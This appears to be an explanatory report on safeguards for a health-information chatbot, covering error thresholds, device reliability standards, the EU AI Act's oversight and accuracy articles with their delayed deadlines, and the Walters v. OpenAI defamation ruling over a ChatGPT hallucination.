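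Refusing one risky group of questions does as much here as having a pharmacist check 135 answers. But this works only because the errors are concentrated in a group that the program can recognise. The table also leaves out what happens to people whose questions the chatbot refuses.

The acceptable number of errors depends on the harm they can do. Raman and colleagues contrast advice on houseplants with advice on health and treat irreversible harm as more severe than reversible harm. They recommend disallowing sensitive uses where uncertainty and estimated risk are both high and the benefits do not justify the risk.

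They also give two examples of reliability standards from healthcare. One is a common threshold for medical devices of 95% reliability, demonstrated with 95% confidence. They attribute the other, 99.99% for emergency-use injectors, to the US Food and Drug Administration. They equate this with one failure in 100,000, but it is one in 10,000. If no test fails, demonstrating the first standard takes 59 tests and the second about 30,000.

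These standards are for devices, so they are only a rough comparison for a chatbot. If 26 errors got through in 1,000 answers, the chatbot would be 97.4% reliable, which is above the first standard, but it would have 260 times as many failures as the 99.99% standard allows.

The advice to disallow some uses is hard to apply, because a developer who needs the fallback doesn't have a reliable measure of uncertainty. On a cautious reading, she should treat unknown uncertainty as high when an error could cause serious harm. A warning might then be enough for a chatbot that answers questions about pharmacy opening times or mild side effects. For questions about dangerous drug combinations, she would need a check that doesn't depend on the user, or she should not let the chatbot answer.

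### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A chatbot that gives medical information is not automatically in this class, so its developer would first have to establish how the law classifies it. Three articles of the Act as adopted are relevant to the fallback:

- **Article 13** requires instructions for use. These have to state the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect it, along with foreseeable risks and the arrangements for human oversight. The instructions are for the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, and not necessarily for its patients.
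- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.
- **Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy and robustness. It says that developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so redundancy is an option and not an obligation.

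An ensemble and a warning would therefore not be enough to comply with the Act. The developer would still need graded answers to state the system's accuracy, even if she had too few to establish calibration. Article 9, on risk management, also sets out an order similar to the one safety engineers use. Eliminating or reducing risks through design comes first, then controls for the risks that remain, then information and training.

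These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postpones them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain uses in employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

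### Walters v. OpenAI

A disclaimer can help a company in court even if it does little for users. On 19 May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in what was apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory output from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely said the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money.

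According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), the judge noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" the journalist that it could give inaccurate information. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that the decision in OpenAI's favor relied not only on these warnings but also on the journalist's admission that he had not believed the output.

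In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman (2025) calls the case "bogus", which suggests that it was a weak test of the law. He also reads the ruling as implying that a company that takes steps against hallucinations cannot have acted with actual malice (knowing or reckless falsehood), which some US defamation claims require.

The ruling does not bind courts in other states, and it concerns damage to a person's reputation, where it matters whether readers took the statement as fact. A claim over a physical injury would raise different questions, such as whether the developer took reasonable care. If the woman believed the chatbot and took the two medicines together, her position would also differ from the journalist's, because he did not believe what he read.
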